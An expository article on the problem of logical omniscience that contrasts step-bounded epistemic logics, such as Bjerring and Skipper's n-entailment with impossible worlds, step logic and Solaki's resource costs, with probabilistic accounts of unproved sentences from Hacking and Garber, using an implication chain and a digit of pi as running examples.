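# Step-Bounded Logics and Probabilities for Unproved Sentences: Two Accounts of Reasoners with Limited Computation

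## Why no real reasoner knows everything its beliefs imply

A reasoner is logically omniscient if it believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, including every logical truth. The standard formal models of belief in philosophy, economics and computer science make every agent logically omniscient, but no actual reasoner is. Someone can accept the axioms of arithmetic without knowing whether a particular hundred-digit number is prime, and a theorem-proving program that stores the same axioms needs time and memory to prove each theorem.

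Researchers have described limited reasoners in two main ways. Step-bounded logics describe what a reasoner can derive in a fixed number of inferences, while probabilistic accounts describe how confident it should be in sentences it has neither proved nor refuted. The best-known recent probabilistic account, logical induction (2016), sets these probabilities through a sort of betting market. Both approaches correct models that assume reasoning takes no computation.

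### Belief as truth in every possible world

The usual model of belief goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. In this model, a possible world is a complete and consistent way things could be. The agent's information rules out some worlds, and the agent believes a sentence if and only if it is true in every world that remains.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who can hear her yard but cannot see it. The yard may contain a hen, a dog, both or neither, so there are four possible worlds. The hen always clucks and the dog never barks. When Zoe hears clucking, she can discard the two worlds without a hen, which leaves one with a hen and a dog and one with only a hen. She knows there is a hen because that is true in both remaining worlds, but she does not know whether there is a dog because that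 is true in only one.

The model represents this kind of ignorance well, but it cannot represent ignorance of logic. Bjerring and Skipper give a short proof in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*. Suppose an agent believes p, and q follows logically from p. Then p is true in every world the agent has not ruled out, and q is true in every possible world where p is true. So q is true in every remaining world, and the agent believes q. A logical truth is true in all possible worlds, so every agent believes every logical truth. The proof holds however hard it is to see that q follows from p.

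The same result follows without mentioning worlds. Standard epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, has a rule that the agent knows every theorem, and an axiom that an agent who knows both p and "if p then q" also knows q. When "if p then q" is a theorem, the agent knows it by the rule. If the agent also knows p, then it knows q by the axiom.

Hintikka noted early on that one may not infer "he knows that q" from "he knows that p" merely because q follows from p, since "the person in question may fail to see that p entails q". His first response was to reinterpret the model as describing what is implicit in a person's knowledge. If q follows from what she knows, then q is "defensible" for her and its denial "indefensible", whether or not she has noticed. Critics objected that "indefensible" faults the proposition, when the problem is the person's limited capacities. Hintikka's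 reading suits an outside observer who wants to know how much information someone's data contain, but it is much less useful for predicting what that person will answer or do.

A reasoner can also miss what its beliefs imply because it lacks a concept. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) adapts an old example about William III of England, who had no concept of nuclear war. "England can avoid war with France" is logically equivalent to "England can avoid war with France, and England either can or cannot avoid nuclear war with France", but William could consider only the first. More time to think would not have helped him. The reasoners discussed from here on understand the sentences they consider but lack the time or memory to work out what follows from them.

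### Inference rules and the chain of ten steps

Logicians use inference rules to describe the reasoning that the possible-worlds model leaves out. An inference rule is a pattern for drawing a new sentence from sentences one already has. The most familiar rule, modus ponens, allows one to conclude q from p and p→q ("if p then q"). A derivation is a finite sequence of sentences, each either a premise or the result of applying a rule to earlier sentences. Bjerring and Skipper count each application of a rule as one step of reasoning. An agent's logical resources then consist of a set R of rules it may use and a step budget n, the number of times it can apply them.

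Here is an example that will recur. An agent believes the following eleven premises:

p0, p0→p1, p1→p2, p2→p3, and so on up to p9→p10.

An agent that believes p0 and the ten conditionals p0→p1 through p9→p10 can derive p1 with one use of modus ponens, p2 with a second, and p10 with a tenth. An agent limited to four uses gets only as far as p4. If each rule combines at most two sentences at a time, no derivation of p10 is shorter, because p10 depends on all eleven premises and combining them takes at least ten steps. A rule that took all eleven premises together would give p10 in one step, so a step count is meaningful only relative to a fixed set of rules.

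The possible-worlds model leaves out these steps. Eleven sentences, each true or false, make 2,048 combinations, and the premises are all true in only one of them, the one where every sentence from p0 to p10 is true. An agent that believes the premises considers only that world possible, so it believes p10 as soon as it accepts the last premise, in the same way that it believes p0.

Real agents draw some of the consequences of their beliefs, so we can't avoid omniscience simply by letting an agent believe any sentences at all, with no logical connection among them. Such an agent might believe p0 and p0→p1 and have no view about p1. Bjerring and Skipper describe someone who sees heavy snow outside and believes that if it snows heavily she should wear a winter jacket. She puts on the jacket, and to explain why, we have to credit her with the small inference from her two beliefs. They call an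 agent logically competent when it can draw at least the easy consequences of what it believes, where "easy" means within n steps in R. (The relation between premises and a conclusion at most n steps away will appear later as n-entailment.) The aim is to describe an agent that is competent without being omniscient, which is difficult because an agent that believes every easy consequence of its beliefs also believes the hard ones.

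### Credences and coherence

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Someone who is 80% confident of rain has credence 0.8 in rain. Bayesian epistemology studies the norms for credences. Its basic norm is coherence, which means that a person's credences should fit a single probability distribution over the logically possible cases. In the simplest setting, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, one lists the possibilities so that exactly one of them must hold, then gives each a weight of zero or more so that the weights add up to 1. The credence in a sentence is the total weight of the possibilities in which it is true.

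Logical omniscience follows at once. If A entails B, every possibility that makes A true also makes B true. The total for B therefore includes everything in the total for A, and perhaps more, so

Cr(A) ≤ Cr(B),

where Cr(A) is the credence in A. A logical truth is true in all the possibilities, so it collects all the weight and gets credence 1. With easy sentences these demands look harmless. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, point out that someone 80% confident of rain should be at least 80% confident of "rain or snow". But the inequality holds for every entailment, including those that would take a lifetime to find.

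Coherence also makes no allowance for the time it takes to work through the chain. Suppose an agent gives each of the eleven premises credence 0.99. The chance that at least one premise is false is then at most 11 × 0.01 = 0.11, so a coherent agent must have credence of at least 0.89 in p10, even before it has used modus ponens once.

*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) gives a case where the coherence requirement fits badly with ordinary judgments of what is reasonable. A first-year logic student has just learned to use truth tables, which check a formula under every combination of true and false for its simplest parts. The student must determine the status of Peirce's Law, ((p→q)→p)→p. The formula is a logical truth, so coherence requires credence 1 from the start. But it seems quite reasonable for the student to begin unsure and grow more confident as each of the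 four rows comes out true.

In 1915 Albert Einstein calculated that general relativity entails the anomalous drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. His confidence in the theory rose, although he had made no new observation. The usual Bayesian rule for changing one's mind, conditionalization, adjusts credences only when new evidence arrives. If Einstein's credences had been coherent, he would already have known the entailment and learned nothing from the calculation.

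### Dutch books

The most influential argument for coherence uses bets. It treats a credence as a price, so if your credence in rain is 0.7, you should be willing to pay up to $7 for a bet that returns $10 if it rains. An agent with credence 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A, which add up to more than 1, will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if A is true and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if A is false. Exactly one of the bets will win, so the agent pays $105, gets back $100, and loses $5 whether or not A is true. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, made at the agent's own odds and certain to lose the agent money whatever is true.

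Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who developed this approach in the 1920s and 1930s, argued in general form that any credences that break the laws of probability leave the agent open to a Dutch book. In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that credences that obey those laws never do, at least with finitely many bets. Because a person can always decline to gamble, many defenders of the argument treat the sure loss as a sign that the credences are faulty and don't base their case on the lost money itself.

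The argument also applies to logical truths. Suppose a student has credence 0.9 in Peirce's Law, and a bookie pays the student $90 for a promise of $100 if the formula is a truth of logic. Since it is, the student must lose $10. But the bookie has to know that the formula holds, which the student does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* makes clear that a loss can be certain without anyone being able to foresee it. Pettigrew traces the difficulty to the choice of cases in which one checks for a loss. If they are only the logically possible worlds, the student loses in all of them. If they also include cases the student has not yet ruled out, Peirce's Law fails in some of them and the student keeps the $90, so the argument no longer shows that the student is irrational.

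### A remote digit of π

The second recurring example is the question of whether the 10^100th decimal digit of π is a 7. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory of personal probability, remarked that someone who had to bet on a remote digit of π would, to comply fully with the theory, have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking took up the remark in 1967 and argued that the same difficulty arises whenever a person has not worked out the consequences of what they know.

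Yuan (2016) observes in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that most people, asked about a digit of π they have not worked out, will give each of the ten possible digits a credence of about 1/10. They do so although the digit is not random and, when Yuan wrote, nobody had proved that the digits of π are evenly spread. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a sentence that logic or computation already settles but the agent has not worked out.

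A coherent agent that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic cannot have credence 1/10 that the 10^100th digit of π is 7. A finite calculation fixes the digit, so the axioms either prove or refute the sentence, and the agent's credence in it must be 1 or 0. Yuan explains this through a theorem that such an agent's credences amount to a probability distribution over the models of the axioms, the mathematical structures in which the axioms hold. The digit is the same in every model, so the distribution gives the sentence probability 1 or 0.

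Some credences about the digit are still worse than others. Suppose an agent gives each of the ten possible digits credence 0.2. A bookie who has never computed any digits of π can sell it ten bets at $20 each, one on each digit, with the winning bet returning $100. The agent pays $200 and gets back $100. With credence 0.1 in each digit, it would have paid $100 for the same bets and broken even. A bookie would have to know the digit to be certain of taking money from an agent with those credences. So an agent may be open to a Dutch book because it made a mistake it could easily have caught, or only because the bookie has done a calculation that was beyond the agent's computing resources.

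### What the agent can derive, and how confident it should be

The chain raises the question of what a limited reasoner can derive with the resources it has. With modus ponens as the only rule and a budget of four, it can derive p1 to p4. The digit raises a different question, how confident the reasoner should be about what it cannot yet derive, and the natural answer there is 1/10.

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the other. Computing the digits of π is in effect a very long derivation, and an agent with a step budget will run out of steps long before the 10^100th digit. It therefore can't derive either "the digit is 7" or "the digit is not 7", but the budget doesn't explain why it should be nine times as confident in the second as in the first. Likewise, an agent's credences don't show what it has derived. An agent with credence 0.95 in p10 may have derived p7 and seen how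 the rest will go, or it may have derived nothing and be guessing from the look of the list, so we can't tell from its credence whether it could answer if asked for p3.

The inferences a limited reasoner can make constrain the credences it should hold. If an agent can infer "the digit is odd" from "the digit is 7" in one short step, it should be at least as confident in the first sentence as in the second, even though it can establish neither. A full account of a limited reasoner has to include how these constraints work, which is much of the difficulty.

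### Why a weaker logic does not help

As Bjerring and Skipper argue, the agent is still idealised if we keep the old models and only replace classical logic with a weaker one. The agent might reason in intuitionistic logic, which does not accept "p or not p" for every p, or in a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not entail everything. It then no longer believes all the classical consequences of its beliefs, but it still believes all the consequences that the weaker logic allows, however remote. They also think that the proposal misdescribes the agent. A program that generates proofs in classical propositional logic uses classical rules throughout, and it falls short of omniscience because it has limited time.

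A weaker logic cannot produce an agent that manages four steps of the chain but not five, because modus ponens holds either for every step or for none. Intuitionistic logic keeps modus ponens, so an intuitionistic agent believes p10 at once, as the classical agent did. Some paraconsistent logics give up modus ponens for the ordinary "if... then", and an agent confined to one of those cannot even reach p1.

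A weaker logic does not solve the problem for credences either. Skipper and Bjerring show that if the weaker logic governs the possibilities over which an agent spreads its credence, the agent must still be certain of every tautology of that logic, and at least as confident in anything the logic derives from a sentence as in the sentence itself. Switching to intuitionistic logic does not help at all with the digit of π, because calculating a digit uses only methods that intuitionistic arithmetic accepts. An intuitionistic agent that is certain of the axioms must therefore have credence 1 or 0 in "the digit is 7".

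## Step-bounded logics: what an agent can derive with n inferences

The basic notion of a step-bounded logic is n-entailment. Premises n-entail a conclusion if one can derive it from them with at most n applications of rules from a set R. Bjerring and Skipper leave R and n open, because an inference that an experienced logician makes at once may take a first-year student some work.

### How n-entailment differs from ordinary entailment

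Suppose an agent believes p→q and ¬q ("not q"), and its only rule is modus tollens, which derives ¬p from these two sentences. Then ¬p is the only new sentence it can derive, however large n is. If its rule set R is instead complete for classical logic, meaning that every classically valid inference has a derivation in R, the agent can derive many more sentences from the same two beliefs, and the number grows with n.

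An agent allowed more steps can still derive everything it could before, since n-entailment requires at most n steps. Adding premises doesn't remove any conclusions either. Bjerring and Skipper assume this about R, so R can't include rules of thumb such as concluding that a bird can fly until one learns that it is a penguin.

Unlike ordinary entailment, n-entailment is not transitive: A can n-entail B and B can n-entail C without A n-entailing C. In the implication chain, with modus ponens as the only rule, the eleven premises 4-entail p4, and the premises together with p4 4-entail p8. But the premises alone do not 4-entail p8, because deriving it from them takes eight steps. The step counts add, so the premises 8-entail p8.

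As n grows, n-entailment with a complete set of rules approaches classical entailment, because every classical consequence has a finite derivation and so is n-entailed for some n. No single n is enough for all of them, since n uses of modus ponens can't derive the final consequent in a chain of n+1 conditionals.

An agent allowed ten inferences therefore reaches p10 in one bout of reasoning, while an agent allowed four stops at p4. If the second agent remembers its conclusions and can reason again, it reaches p8 in its second bout and p10 in its third. An agent allowed only one inference per bout gets there in ten. Given enough bouts, agents that remember their conclusions all end up with the same beliefs, so n limits what an agent can answer now but not what it can eventually derive. To limit that as well, we would have to limit the number of bouts or the agent's memory. For example, if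 the agent allowed four inferences forgets its conclusions after each bout, it never gets past p4.

### Why an agent can't believe every easy consequence

The obvious way to describe a competent agent with a budget of n is to require that it believe everything its beliefs n-entail. This makes the agent omniscient with respect to R, even if n is 1. Here is the argument for the chain and a budget of four:

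1. The agent believes the eleven premises.
2. The agent believes everything that its beliefs 4-entail.
3. The premises 4-entail p4, so by line 2 the agent believes p4.
4. The premises and p4 together 4-entail p8, so by line 2 the agent believes p8.
5. The premises and p8 together 4-entail p10, so by line 2 the agent believes p10.

Unlike in the three bouts of reasoning, no time passes between these lines. Line 2 is a condition on what the agent believes at a single moment, so the agent must believe p4, p8 and p10 from the start. The same is true of any conclusion derivable from the agent's beliefs. Each line of the derivation follows from earlier lines by one rule application, so if the agent believes the earlier lines, it believes the next one too, and so on down to the conclusion. If R is complete, the agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs.

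Rasmussen (2015), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*, gives the argument in reverse. Suppose an agent believes the premises of a proof but not its conclusion. The proof must contain a first line that the agent doesn't believe, and the agent believes everything that line is inferred from. So any agent that isn't omniscient with respect to its own rules fails to believe something it could infer in a single step.

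The argument assumes that each application of a rule is easy. In the chain, every sentence is short, and the tenth use of modus ponens is no harder than the first. Rules may be harder to apply to longer sentences, and Rasmussen's own example of something an agent might miss is an unwieldy string of "and"s built from two simple sentences, but this objection doesn't affect the chain.

The philosopher Mark Jago accepts that real agents must miss some easy consequences, but finds it strange to describe a rational agent as believing p and p→q while failing to believe q. In Jago's models, it is never determinate that an agent misses any particular easy consequence. Jago compares this to a row of colour samples that shade gradually away from red, where red has to end somewhere but we can't find the place.

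Bjerring and Skipper reply with a simple artificial agent, which in terms of the chain believes only the eleven premises and can use modus ponens once. The only easy consequence of its beliefs is p1, so we know exactly which one it misses. This seems right for a program that stores its beliefs as a list we can read, but it is less clear for people, whose beliefs nobody can list. Bjerring and Skipper also consider an agent that answers "yes" when asked about each easy consequence in turn. Its answers are good evidence that it believes all of them, yet it must have failed to believe at least one. There is no puzzle if being asked prompts the agent to make the inference, because it can then lack a belief before the question and have it afterwards.

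### Impossible worlds and how they expand

Bjerring and Skipper therefore distinguish what an agent believes from what it can come to believe by reasoning. Their model adds impossible worlds to the usual possible worlds. An impossible world is a set of sentences that is incomplete, inconsistent or both, and the model contains one for every such set. A sentence is true at an impossible world if it belongs to the set, and false if its negation does. So a sentence can be both true and false at an impossible world, or neither.

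The agent still believes p, written Bp, if p is true at every world it considers possible, but those worlds may now include impossible ones. The agent is then no longer logically omniscient, because for any two different sentences some impossible world contains one and lacks the other. Without further conditions, the agent also loses its competence, since nothing guarantees that an agent that believes p0 and p0→p1 can infer anything from them.

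The agent's competence comes from letting worlds expand. An n-expansion of an impossible world is an impossible world that contains all of the original's sentences and adds only sentences that those sentences n-entail. A possible world already contains everything that follows from its sentences, so its only expansion is itself.

Suppose an agent considers only one world possible, the impossible world that contains the eleven premises of the chain and nothing else. If modus ponens is its only rule, a 4-expansion can add any of the sixteen selections from p1, p2, p3 and p4, including the empty one. Adding only p4 describes an agent that keeps its conclusion but not the steps that led to it.

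Usually the agent considers many worlds possible. To represent a bout of reasoning, we replace each of them with one of its n-expansions, and the new collection of worlds is a belief state that the agent can reach. Bjerring and Skipper then introduce two operators:

- ⟨n⟩p is true if p holds in at least one belief state that the agent can reach in n steps.
- [n]p is true if p holds in every belief state that the agent can reach in n steps.

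For the agent with the chain, Bp1 is false, because p1 isn't in its only world. ⟨4⟩Bp4 is true, because one of the sixteen expansions contains p4, and ⟨4⟩Bp5 is false, because none contains p5. Two bouts in a row make ⟨4⟩⟨4⟩Bp8 true, and three make ⟨4⟩⟨4⟩⟨4⟩Bp10 true. The formula [n]Bp is true exactly when Bp is, because the agent can use its n steps to infer only what it already believes, and expansions never remove sentences.

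An agent's answers can therefore depend on the order of the questions. If we ask the four-step agent about p10 straight away, it can't answer. If we ask about p4, then p8, then p10, and it remembers each answer, it will say "yes" every time. A questioner who knows the derivation can guide the agent through it.

An agent in this model can also have contradictory beliefs, because an impossible world can contain both p and ¬p. Bjerring and Skipper leave open what the agent should do when it discovers a contradiction. A rule for inferring anything from a contradiction can be included if one favours classical logic, or left out if one favours a paraconsistent logic. Even with the rule, a small budget limits what the agent can infer this way. If the contradiction takes fifty steps to derive, an agent with four steps won't reach it in one bout.

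### How the costs of separate inferences add up

Bjerring and Skipper's main theorem concerns an agent that has to derive some of its premises before it can use them. Suppose that premises p1 to pk n-entail q, and that the agent can come to believe the first premise in m1 steps, the second in m2 steps, and so on up to mk. In the notation above, ⟨m1⟩Bp1, …, ⟨mk⟩Bpk are all true. Then

⟨m1 + m2 + … + mk + n⟩Bq

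is true as well. If an agent can reach p in one step and p→q in two, one use of modus ponens takes it to q, so it can believe q after 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps.

The proof treats the agent's worlds one at a time. In each world, m1 steps are enough to add the first premise, m2 to add the second, and so on. These derivations can be done one after another because extra sentences never block an inference. After m1 + … + mk steps the world contains all k premises, and n more steps add q. Because the model has an impossible world for every incomplete or inconsistent set of sentences, it also has one for the enlarged set. Doing this for every world gives a belief state in which q is true in every world, so the agent believes q.

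The total can be higher than necessary, because two derivations may share steps. Suppose the chain agent can also join two sentences with "and", and must derive "p3 and p4". It can derive p3 in three steps and p4 in four, so the theorem gives 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 steps. But the derivation of p4 already includes p3, so five steps are enough.

If the agent already believes premises that n-entail q, the theorem simplifies to the claim that it can come to believe q in n steps. This replaces the axiom of standard epistemic logic that an agent that knows p and p→q also knows q. A similar result replaces the rule that the agent knows every theorem. If the rules in R prove Peirce's Law from no premises in, say, twelve steps, then an agent with a budget of twelve can come to believe it, though it may not believe it yet. With a complete set of rules and no limit on n, the agent can come to believe exactly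 what it already believes in the standard model.

The theorem guarantees that an agent can reach certain conclusions, but it doesn't rule out others. Suppose the agent believes "a or b", a→c and b→c, and considers two impossible worlds possible. Both worlds contain these three sentences, and one also contains a while the other contains b. In each world c is one use of modus ponens away, so ⟨1⟩Bc is true. But the agent believes neither a nor b. To derive c from its beliefs, it would have to reason by cases, inferring c once on the assumption that a and again on the assumption that b, then combining the results. Bjerring and Skipper write that an agent can't reach anything more than n steps from its beliefs. That holds if the agent's only world contains just its beliefs, as with the chain, but not in general.

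### Reasoning by the clock

Drapkin and Perlis, in *Step-Logics* (1986), proposed studying the steps of reasoning at any given time rather than the set of all conclusions ever reached. In step logic, each belief is held at a particular time, and an agent that believes p and p→q at time i believes q at time i+1. The collapse argument doesn't apply, because it needs p and q to belong to the same belief state, and here the agent doesn't believe q until one step later. An agent that starts with the chain's premises at time 0 believes p4 at time 4 and p10 at time 10.

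However, a derivation can take fewer clock ticks than inferences, because in the usual form of step logic the agent makes every available inference at each tick. Suppose that besides modus ponens it has a rule for deriving a→c from a→b and b→c. It can then combine the eleven premises in pairs, leaving six relevant sentences after one tick, then three, then two, and finally p10 alone. This takes four ticks, although the total work is still ten inferences.

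The agent can also reason about the time. In *Reasoning Situated in Time I*, Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990) describe a kind of self-reference in which the passage of time affects the course of the deduction. This matters in the puzzle discussed in *Step-Logic and the Three-Wise-Men Problem* (1991). Each of three wise men has a white spot on his forehead, which only the other two can see, and all three know that at least one spot is white. One of them can work out that his own spot is white because the others have had time to reach an answer and have said nothing. A model without a clock can't represent that reasoning. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis also treat correcting an error as much the same as withdrawing a conclusion because of new information, whereas in Bjerring and Skipper's model reasoning only adds beliefs.

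Kurt Konolige's earlier deduction model of belief does not count inference steps. As Rasmussen describes it, the agent's beliefs are closed under a set of rules that may be incomplete. This avoids classical omniscience, but if modus ponens is among the rules, the agent believes p10 from the start.

### Thinking without a step count

In *Reasoning about Rational, but not Logically Omniscient Agents* (1997), Duc argued that weakening epistemic logic until the agent is no longer omniscient tends to leave the agent logically ignorant. Duc instead rewrote the axioms so that knowledge comes from thinking. In Duc's version of the standard axiom, an agent that knows p and p→q will know q after some course of thought. To express this, Duc added an operator ⟨F⟩, where ⟨F⟩p means that p is true after some finite sequence of reasoning steps by the agent.

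The resulting system doesn't even prove that an agent that knows "p and q" knows p. It does prove that an agent can come to know every tautology of propositional logic and every propositional consequence of what it knows. This requires assuming that the agent doesn't forget what it knows while it thinks. Duc restricts that assumption because an agent that doesn't know p now may know it after thinking, so the assumption can't apply to the agent's knowledge that it doesn't know p.

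Duc's operator ⟨F⟩ does not specify how many inferences the agent needs. On the chain, it applies to p10 as well as p1, and it would still apply if the chain had a million links. Duc also gave axioms without a model of worlds in which to check them, so it was unclear whether they captured everything that should hold of such an agent. Bjerring and Skipper's semantics provides both a count of inferences and a model.

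### Rules that cost more than others

Counting steps gives every rule the same weight, but people find some inferences harder than others. For example, psychologists have found that people do worse with modus tollens than with modus ponens. Rasmussen (the Skipper of Bjerring and Skipper, under an earlier name) assigns each rule a number for the effort it takes and records the order in which the agent applies the rules. An agent that knows ¬¬p and p→q can come to know "p and q" by removing the double negation, using modus ponens and then joining the results. The total effort is the sum of the numbers for those three rules.

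*The Effort of Reasoning* (Solaki 2022) goes further and gives the agent a limited capacity, which is a list of amounts of resources such as time and memory. Applying a rule uses up a set amount of each resource, and the agent can apply a rule only if it has that rule available and has enough of every resource left. The work extends a model that Solaki published with Sonja Smets in 2018.

Solaki works through the muddy children puzzle with two children, a and b, who both have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not its own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether either knows that it is muddy. Child b says no. Child a can now reason that if a were clean, b would have seen a clean forehead, worked out that b must be the muddy one and said yes. By contraposition, if b said no, then a is muddy. Since b did say no, a concludes by modus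 ponens that a is muddy.

In Solaki's example, turning the conditional around takes 5 units of time and 2 of memory, and modus ponens takes 2 of each. Child a starts with 5 units of time and 7 of memory. Turning the conditional around uses up all its time, so it can't apply modus ponens and never answers. It could have applied modus ponens twice, though, since that takes only 4 units of each resource. A single number n can't describe this child, because n would have to be at least 2 for one problem and less than 2 for the other.

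Solaki objects that Bjerring and Skipper don't explain where n comes from, or why the agent's reasoning stops when it does. The criticism is fair if we want to predict what people will do, and costs and capacities do explain why the child stops. But the numbers in the example are only illustrations, and Solaki leaves the real values to experiments. For a program that runs a fixed number of inferences of the same kind, a step count may be enough.

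Solaki's account also differs in how worlds change, because it excludes worlds that contain both a sentence and its negation. When an inference would add a sentence that openly contradicts another sentence in a world, the agent discards that world. In Solaki's *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Resource-Bounded Agents*, Alice knows that if a card has an even number on one side, it is red on the other, and she sees a card whose visible side is brown. At first she also considers a world in which that card has an even number. Once she uses modus tollens, she can discard it. Agents in the paper can also learn and forget rules, so Alice may fail either because modus tollens takes more resources than she has or because she doesn't have the rule.

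The definition of a step matters as much as the resources each step uses. In *A Logical Theory of Belief Dynamics for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Balbiani, Fernández-Duque and Lorini, 2016), agents have explicit beliefs in working memory and background knowledge in long-term memory. An agent can infer q from an explicit belief p if its background knowledge includes p→q. But background knowledge includes all its logical consequences. If it contains the ten conditionals p0→p1, …, p9→p10, it also contains p0→p10, so an agent that explicitly believes p0 can infer p10 in one step. The model is useful for describing how agents draw on what they know, but the number of inferences doesn't measure how much work a derivation takes.

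### Paying for evidence

Agents also use up resources when they gather evidence, and *Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) models this with a budget. In one of its examples, a robot explores a network of places, and each path uses some of its battery. In another, an observer watching a stream of binary digits has to wait longer to see more of them. The logic includes sentences of the form F_a p, meaning that the agent can obtain evidence for p with resource a. If the agent can get evidence for p with a and evidence for q with b, it can get evidence for "p and q" with a and b together.

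The framework represents resources with semirings, which are structures with one operation for combining two resources and another for choosing between them. The same logic can therefore describe numerical resources, such as battery charge or waiting time, and non-numerical ones, such as the roles a user needs in order to see certain databases.

Inference takes no resources in this logic. One of its rules is that if q follows from p, then any resource that gets the agent evidence for p also gets it evidence for q. An agent with enough resources to get evidence for all eleven premises of the chain together can therefore get evidence for p10, and for every other consequence of the premises, without using any more. Majer and colleagues recognise that hard mathematical proofs can take substantial resources, so they don't generally assume that an agent can get evidence for tautologies without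 any. But the rule implies that all tautologies require the same resources, because each follows from every other, so evidence for Peirce's Law can't require more than evidence for "p or not p".

The step budget in Bjerring and Skipper's model limits an agent's inferences but not its premises, whereas a budget on premises does the reverse. Neither budget is enough on its own for an agent that is limited in both, such as a program that buys search results and then reasons about them.

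### Sentences beyond the budget

An agent with a step budget could not work out the 10^100th digit of π. Nor can it derive that the next million digits include at least one 7, or that they include none. For an agent that can make a million inferences, ⟨n⟩B is false of both sentences. Nearly everyone would regard the first as almost certain and the second as absurd, but Bjerring and Skipper's logic gives the agent no reason to prefer one to the other.

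The smallest n needed to derive a sentence measures the length of its derivation, so ranking sentences by it doesn't help an agent judge those it hasn't derived. With true premises and sound rules, a false sentence has no derivation at any n, while a true one may have a derivation that is astronomically long. An agent that has derived neither can't tell these cases apart from its budget. Even when a true sentence has a short derivation, the agent learns its rank only by finding that derivation, and then it no longer needs the ranking. The same difficulty arises if we limit the length of the proofs an agent may search instead of the number of its inferences.

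The logic can't represent partial progress either, such as that of the student who grows more confident of Peirce's Law with each row of the truth table. An agent either believes the formula or doesn't, and the remaining steps either fit the budget or don't. Skipper and Bjerring have since used impossible worlds to describe credences as well as beliefs. The operator ⟨n⟩ also doesn't specify which n inferences the agent should make. It requires only that some sequence of n steps leads to the conclusion, so it can't help an agent choose whether to work on the first or the second sentence about π.

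## Earlier ways to give probabilities to unproved sentences

An agent that can derive neither of two sentences about π still needs a basis for trusting one more than the other. Ordinary probability theory can represent these degrees of trust, but its rules depend on what is logically possible. If not-A is logically impossible, A must have probability 1. If A and B cannot logically both be true, the probability of "A or B" must be the sum of their probabilities. Early attempts to adapt the theory to limited reasoners changed what counts as possible in these rules.

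### Hacking: what the agent does not know to be false

Hacking's 1967 paper *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* replaces logical possibility with personal possibility. A sentence is personally possible for an agent if the agent does not know it is false. A student who has not finished the truth table for Peirce's Law does not know that the law's negation is false, so Hacking's rules allow the student a credence of 0.9 in the law. Once the last row comes out true, the student knows the law, and the rules require credence 1.

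Hacking uses "know" in a narrow sense, in which someone can know p, know "if p then q", know how to use modus ponens, and still not know q "simply because he has not thought of putting them together". The narrow sense is necessary because if people always knew whatever followed by modus ponens from what they know, omniscience would return, as it did for belief.

Hacking also limits the bookie to what the agent knows, so the bookie can't spot the bet on Peirce's Law that is certain to cost the student $10.

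Eells argues in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990) that this makes the theory too weak. If the agent hasn't noticed that its credences are incoherent, a bookie with the same knowledge hasn't noticed either, so the agent counts as rational. The agent that gives each of the ten possible digits of π credence 0.2 breaks none of Hacking's rules if it has never considered that the digits exclude one another. It could also have credence 0.99 in p0 and in p0→p1 and credence 0.01 in p1, as long as it never puts the three together. Skipper and Bjerring, whose own account gives credences a step budget, make the same criticism.

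### Garber: learning that one sentence entails another

Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), tried to explain cases like Einstein's calculation of Mercury's orbit. The philosopher Clark Glymour had pointed out in 1980 that conditioning on evidence e cannot support a new hypothesis h if the agent is already certain of e, because P(h|e), the probability of h given e, then equals P(h). Garber's answer is that Einstein became more confident in h because he discovered that h entails e, not because of e itself. This requires Einstein's credence in "h entails e" to have been below 1 before the discovery.

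The statistician I. J. Good had suggested a simpler treatment, in which an agent that discovers the entailment sets P(e|h) to 1 and adjusts its other credences until they are coherent again. Garber objects that many adjustments would restore coherence, some raising P(h) and others lowering it. In Einstein's case there is nothing to adjust, because an agent certain of e already has P(e|h) = 1.

Garber instead treats probability theory as a pocket calculator for one problem at a time, not as the design for a robot scientist that can express everything. The agent enters only the sentences that matter to the problem, such as h, e and "h entails e", written h⊢e. The method treats each sentence as atomic, ignoring its inner structure. The possible cases are all the combinations of true and false for these sentences. Since h⊢e is true in some cases and false in others, an agent can have any credence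 in it and still be coherent over those cases.

So far nothing connects the symbol ⊢ with entailment, so Garber adds a condition:

P(A and B and A⊢B) = P(A and A⊢B).

The agent gives probability zero to cases in which A is true, A entails B, and B is false. Garber proves that an agent can satisfy this condition and still be uncertain about almost every entailment.

Garber also gives a numerical example. The agent is certain of e and divides its credence among four cases:

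| | h entails e | h does not entail e |
|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Its credence in h is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. When it discovers that h entails e, only the middle column remains, and its credence in h rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

The increase depends on the agent thinking the entailment more likely if h is true (0.3/0.4 = 0.75) than if h is false (0.1/0.6, or about 0.17). Garber could not find an illuminating general account of when agents should think this. An example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey shows that they sometimes shouldn't. Suppose someone discovers that a theory of acupuncture implies the correct value for the effect of gravity on the colour of light. They should then trust the theory less, because a theory of acupuncture that implies this probably implies everything, which would make it inconsistent. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*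 (2017), argues that no approach like Garber's can solve the problem of old evidence, and that ordinary Bayesian theory already has a solution.

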